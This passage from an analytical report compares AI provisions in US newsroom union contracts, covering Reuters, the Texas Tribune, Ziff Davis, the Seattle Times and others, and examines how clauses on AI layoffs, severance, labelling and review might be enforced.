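While the McClatchy unions waited for rulings on their existing contracts, journalists at the news agency Reuters were negotiating a new one. The Reuters Guild represents nearly 300 people, whose contract expired in December 2025. On November 16, 2026, after more than a year of bargaining, they voted to authorize a strike. Nearly 96% took part, and 94% of those voted yes, according to The NewsGuild's *Unionized journalists at Reuters overwhelmingly authorize strike* (2026).

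By then the Guild had filed five charges with the NLRB, accusing management of bargaining in bad faith, illegally taking work away from union members and trying to intimidate them, among other things. A newsletter from The NewsGuild described the vote as authorizing an unfair labor practice strike. As at ProPublica, strikers would be protected from permanent replacement only if the company had actually broken the law.

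The union said that management had rejected its proposals for human oversight of AI-generated content, "reasonable compensation" for people whose jobs AI might eliminate, and a share of the revenue from AI licensing. The refusal of compensation is a little surprising, since ProPublica's managers had offered extra severance for AI layoffs while resisting a ban on them.

The union also said the proposed raises fell short of inflation, which was nearly 4%, and depended partly on merit ratings that managers gave out on a bell curve. It objected to a proposal that would let managers spend all their time reporting and writing. That objection resembles the worry about AI, because in both cases the unit's work would go to someone or something outside the contract.

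Pay may have mattered most. Andy Sullivan, a Reuters reporter in Washington, said in Hell Gate's *Hundreds of Reuters Journalists Are Ready to Strike* (2026) that members needed more than management was offering. These descriptions of the company's proposals come from the union's side, and Thomson Reuters, which owns the agency, did not respond to Hell Gate's request for comment.

Reuters journalists had last walked out in 2022, for 24 hours. An open-ended strike would have been their first since 1980, according to a Poynter report quoted in *Reuters journalists authorize strike amid concerns over AI protections and wages* (Culpepper, 2026). The 1980 strike lasted 24 days and spread to Canada and the United Kingdom.

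On December 7, three weeks after the vote, the two sides reached a tentative three-year deal. It raises wages by 12%, sets fairness standards for discretionary pay, protects workers on visas and includes "new guardrails on AI," according to *Reuters union reaches tentative three-year deal* (Roush, 2026). Members were due to vote on it the next day. Scott DiSavino, who chairs the unit, credited the deal partly to strike preparations.

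The raises come to about 4% a year, so they would roughly keep up with inflation if it stayed at its November rate. Managers have apparently kept some discretion over pay, since the contract sets standards for it.

The AI terms are harder to judge, because "guardrails" could mean a ban on AI layoffs or a committee that meets twice a year. The union probably didn't win a share of licensing revenue, since no American newsroom union appears to have done so and this one would have had every reason to announce it. It may have won some form of human oversight or severance, which other publishers had already accepted.

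### The Texas Tribune

The union at the Texas Tribune, a nonprofit outlet in Austin, represents more than 50 people, including reporters, photographers, engineers, accountants and event staff. They organized after the Tribune's first layoffs, which cut 10% of the staff in 2023. They approved their first contract unanimously after two years of talks, according to The NewsGuild's *Texas Tribune Guild members secure raises, AI protections and guaranteed benefits* (May 2026).

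The contract protects journalists from AI more strongly than it protects their colleagues:

- Journalists: the Tribune may not lay them off to replace their news-gathering and reporting work with AI.
- Other staff: the Tribune may lay them off, but owes them eight extra weeks of severance if it does so "solely for the purpose of implementing AI."

The contract also has guidelines on the use of AI and some protection for longer-serving staff in layoffs. ProPublica's union also sought seniority protections and a ban on AI layoffs, but has not reported winning either.

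The Tribune's raises are much smaller than ProPublica's. Most of its staff get 3% in 2026, and everyone gets at least 1% in each of the next two years, plus 2% for every three years they stay. The smallest raise at ProPublica is 13% over four years. The Tribune's staff may have accepted less money in exchange for more security, but the Tribune may also have had less to offer. The union's chair, Alejandro Serrano, said the newsroom was facing financial challenges when talks began.

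### What "replace" would require

A 2023 case shows what a union might have to prove under the Tribune's clause. That August, G/O Media laid off the four-person team at Gizmodo en Español, the Spanish edition of its technology site, in favor of AI translation, Poynter reported. A month earlier, G/O Media's chief executive had told Vox that the company would not use AI to replace staff.

If the four had worked under the Tribune's clause, the union could easily have shown that software had taken over people's work. But it would also have had to show that the work was news-gathering or reporting, and the company could have argued that translating English articles was neither. If the team had also reported its own stories in Spanish, the company could have said that AI hadn't replaced that work because nobody was doing it anymore.

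The union would also have to prove why management laid people off. G/O Media's switch to AI was obvious, but another employer might lay off reporters during a bad year and introduce an AI reporting tool six months later. The union would then need emails or budget plans showing that managers already had the tool in mind.

In 2024, Justin Murphy of the Rochester union asked Gannett for a broader promise that AI would not replace "the work of journalists or the journalists themselves," according to Digiday. Under that wording, a union could object when software took over reporting, even if everyone kept their job.

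### What "solely" would require

In a hypothetical case, the Tribune buys software to process invoices and donations in the same month that it loses a large grant. It lays off one of its two accountants and cites both the software and the lost grant in a memo.

The accountant would probably not get the eight extra weeks, worth about $9,500 on a salary of $62,000. Even if the union proved that the software had taken over most of the accountant's work, it could still lose, because AI was not the only reason. The union would have to show that the lost grant played no part in the decision.

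The Tribune might argue that "solely" excludes a layoff from the severance even if no grant was lost. Employers usually buy software to save money, so managers could say that saving money was the purpose and AI just the method. An arbitrator would probably reject that argument, since it would leave almost nobody eligible. Still, the union would have been much better off with "mainly".

These readings rely on the union's summary of the contract. An arbitrator would start from the contract's own wording, which may be clearer.

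### How the clauses compare

The table compares the Tribune's AI terms with those at five other publishers. The union can ordinarily enforce any of these terms by filing a grievance, so the last column lists only other means of enforcement. A dash means the available description doesn't mention the subject.

| Publisher | Notice | Layoffs and pay | Disclosure | Bylines and likeness | Enforcement besides grievances |
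|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Tribune | – | No layoffs to replace journalists' reporting; extra severance for others | – | – | – |
| ABC News | Before AI enters newsroom workflows | No layoffs of current employees due to generative AI | – | – | Bargaining over AI's impact; two meetings a year |
| The New Republic | – | No layoffs, filling of vacancies or pay cuts through AI | – | – | – |
| CalMatters | – | AI can't replace any employee's position | Clear label on work produced with generative AI | – | – |
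| Ziff Davis | "Reasonable advance notice" to a joint committee | No layoffs "as a result of" generative AI; no cuts to base salary | Conspicuous label | Consent before AI impersonates an employee | Discussion in the committee before launch |
| Slate | Notice and details before any editorial use | – | – | Staff can contest or remove a byline | – |

The Writers Guild of America East (WGAE), a different union from the NewsGuild, represents staff at ABC and Slate. CJR described the ABC terms, and the Slate terms come from WGAE's *Press Room* (2026). The terms at the other NewsGuild units come from NewsGuild or CWA's *Ziff Davis Creators Guild (ZDCG) 2024 Contract Negotiations on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

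The ProPublica union took two newsrooms as models, Grist and CalMatters, but Poynter's account gives no details of Grist's clause. CalMatters doesn't let AI replace any employee's position, while the Tribune's ban covers only some employees.

Even so, the rule didn't prevent layoffs within days of ratification. They affected seven people, and up to five more would have lost their jobs if the union had not suggested savings, according to NewsGuild. The union did not blame AI, so it had no reason to invoke the clause.

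The ban at ABC covers "current" employees. That could mean anyone working there at the time of a layoff, or only people who worked there when the contract took effect in early 2025, in which case it protects fewer of the staff each year. The company must also negotiate over AI's impact, which gives the union more influence than a right to discuss a tool would.

The New Republic's clause is the broadest on jobs because it also covers vacancies and pay. Staff may use AI as a "complementary tool" in editorial work but not as the "primary tool" for creating that work, according to The NewsGuild. A writer who asks a chatbot for a draft and then rewrites every paragraph might not know whether they had broken that rule.

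Staff at CBS News's streaming channel who lose their jobs to AI get 1.5 times their standard severance, according to TheWrap's *CBS News 24/7 Union Ratifies Contract With AI Guardrails*. Someone entitled to 16 weeks would get another eight, the same extra amount as at the Tribune, but someone entitled to four weeks would get only two more. The CBS formula therefore adds more than the Tribune's fixed amount only for people entitled to more than 16 weeks.

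### The Ziff Davis clause

CWA has published the full text of the AI clause at Ziff Davis, where the union represented staff at PCMag, Mashable and Lifehacker. The company told negotiators in 2024 that it had no plans for new AI tools. A union survey found that some members already used AI for emails and feedback on ideas, and that job security was their main concern. The union decided to restrict the AI use that management could impose while leaving members free to use AI by choice.

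The union says two events gave it leverage. In May 2024, the news site Futurism reported that AdVon Commerce, a company behind AI-generated articles with fake bylines, had once listed Ziff Davis as a client. The listing made Ziff Davis's assurances harder to accept, though it didn't prove that the company had published such articles. In July, 92% of the unit pledged to strike on Amazon's Prime Day, an important day for Ziff Davis's revenue. The company then agreed to the clause.

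The layoff ban applies only to generative AI, which the clause defines as technology that can create content through machine learning. The definition excludes "existing technologies" such as grammar checkers. Many grammar checkers now use language models and can rewrite whole paragraphs, so the two sides could disagree about whether the ban covers a new version of an old product.

The disclosure rule is broader. It requires a label whenever the company uses AI to "create, curate, or modify" content, and isn't limited to generative AI. Read literally, it would require a label even on a list of related articles picked by an algorithm. To avoid this, a company could argue that the clause's examples are all about AI-generated content.

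The clause gives the union notice of new tools and a chance to discuss them but, unlike Politico's, no right to bargain over them. Ziff Davis could launch a tool over the committee's objections, as long as it kept the promises on layoffs, pay, labels and human review. The clause calls for "reasonable" notice, so an arbitrator would have to decide whether a week was enough.

The editorial review requirement is stronger because no AI-generated content may appear without review by a person "with editing responsibilities." A product manager's approval would not be enough, though it might be at ProPublica.

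### The Seattle Times

Management at The Seattle Times has agreed to limit what AI does but not to protect every job from it. In May 2026, the union was negotiating for 170 newsroom staff and for workers in marketing, circulation and operations, according to The STAND's *Seattle Times* (2026). The union said management had rejected its proposals on AI layoffs and told negotiators that "journalism doesn't mean journalists."

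That remark comes from the union's social media posts, which give little context. Management may have meant that a promise to produce journalism is not a promise to employ particular people. ProPublica's AI policy also did not promise to employ particular people.

On September 30, union members at the Seattle Times picketed outside the paper's offices at lunchtime. The company had already agreed that AI would not interview sources or write stories. According to Kaste (2026), in *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI, calling for job protections*, the union wanted a guarantee that AI would not replace any newsroom job, and said copy editors and photographers still had no protection. Neither side has announced a contract since.

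The company's concession would rule out AI-written stories like those at The Plain Dealer. If a reporter resigned, the paper also couldn't give the writing to AI instead of hiring someone. The Tribune's clause, as its union describes it, prevents only layoffs.

But much depends on what counts as writing. McClatchy's managers said their AI tool only reformatted reporters' work. If The Seattle Times took the same view, it could publish AI-written summaries and explainers based on its own articles and say it had kept its word. The union would want the contract to mention rewrites explicitly.

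The promise does little to protect copy editors, because the paper could use software to check spelling, style and facts, then cut the copy desk in half, without having AI interview anyone or write a story. Photographers are somewhat better protected, since software can't attend a fire or a football game. But a reporter with a phone can, and AI tools could make the reporter's pictures easier to publish.

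Readers might accept some use of AI. The STAND cited a Reuters Institute survey in six countries, in which an average of 12% of people were comfortable with news made entirely by AI. That rose to 21% when a person oversaw the process, 43% when a person led it with some help from AI, and 62% when people did all the work. The Seattle promise would rule out the two least popular methods but still allow the paper to use AI for editing. Management could reasonably say that it had protected readers' trust, but copy editors could still lose their jobs.

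### How many contracts mention AI

The NewsGuild's president told Axios in July 2026 that 85 to 90 of the union's contracts had AI provisions, which is still its latest published count. That was up from 57 in February 2026, 43 in September 2025 and over 35 in May 2025.

If the union still has about 283 contracts, nearly a third of them now cover AI. The number with AI language rose very quickly, by 28 to 33 between the February and July counts. If contracts last three years on average, about 43 would have come up for renewal in that time. To account for the increase through renewals alone, unions would have had to win AI terms in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of them. That is possible, given how common the demand had become, and first contracts would have added some. The union may also have counted more thoroughly in July.

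The count gives every contract the same weight, even if its AI clause is weak. Journalists at three newspapers in Skagit County, Washington, ratified a two-year contract on September 4, 2026, after a three-day strike in July. The owner, Adams MultiMedia, must tell the union when it changes its rules on AI, and the union can then negotiate over the effects. But the company can change the rules whenever it likes, according to *Skagit News Workers settle for deal* (Fletcher, 2026). Cameron Martinez, a reporter at the Skagit Valley Herald, called the deal a good compromise but not "the real solid ruling that I was hoping for."

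A contract with that clause adds one to the total, and so does The New Republic's. An AI clause can also favor the employer. Gannett's 2024 draft for Rochester would have let the company produce some news with AI, and it presumably would have counted too if the union had signed it.

The number of contracts is also a poor guide to how many people have protection. A new contract at The New York Times would cover about 1,500 people, while the Tribune's covers a little over 50. According to The NewsGuild, its Maine local recently replaced separate contracts at three newspapers with one that also covers staff at other papers. If all three old contracts had contained AI clauses, the change would have reduced the count by two while protecting more people.

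The NewsGuild's total excludes contracts that other unions negotiate, such as those at ABC News and Slate. Most journalists have no union contract. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey, about one in six journalists at US news outlets belonged to a union, CJR reported. Another 41% said they would join one if they could.
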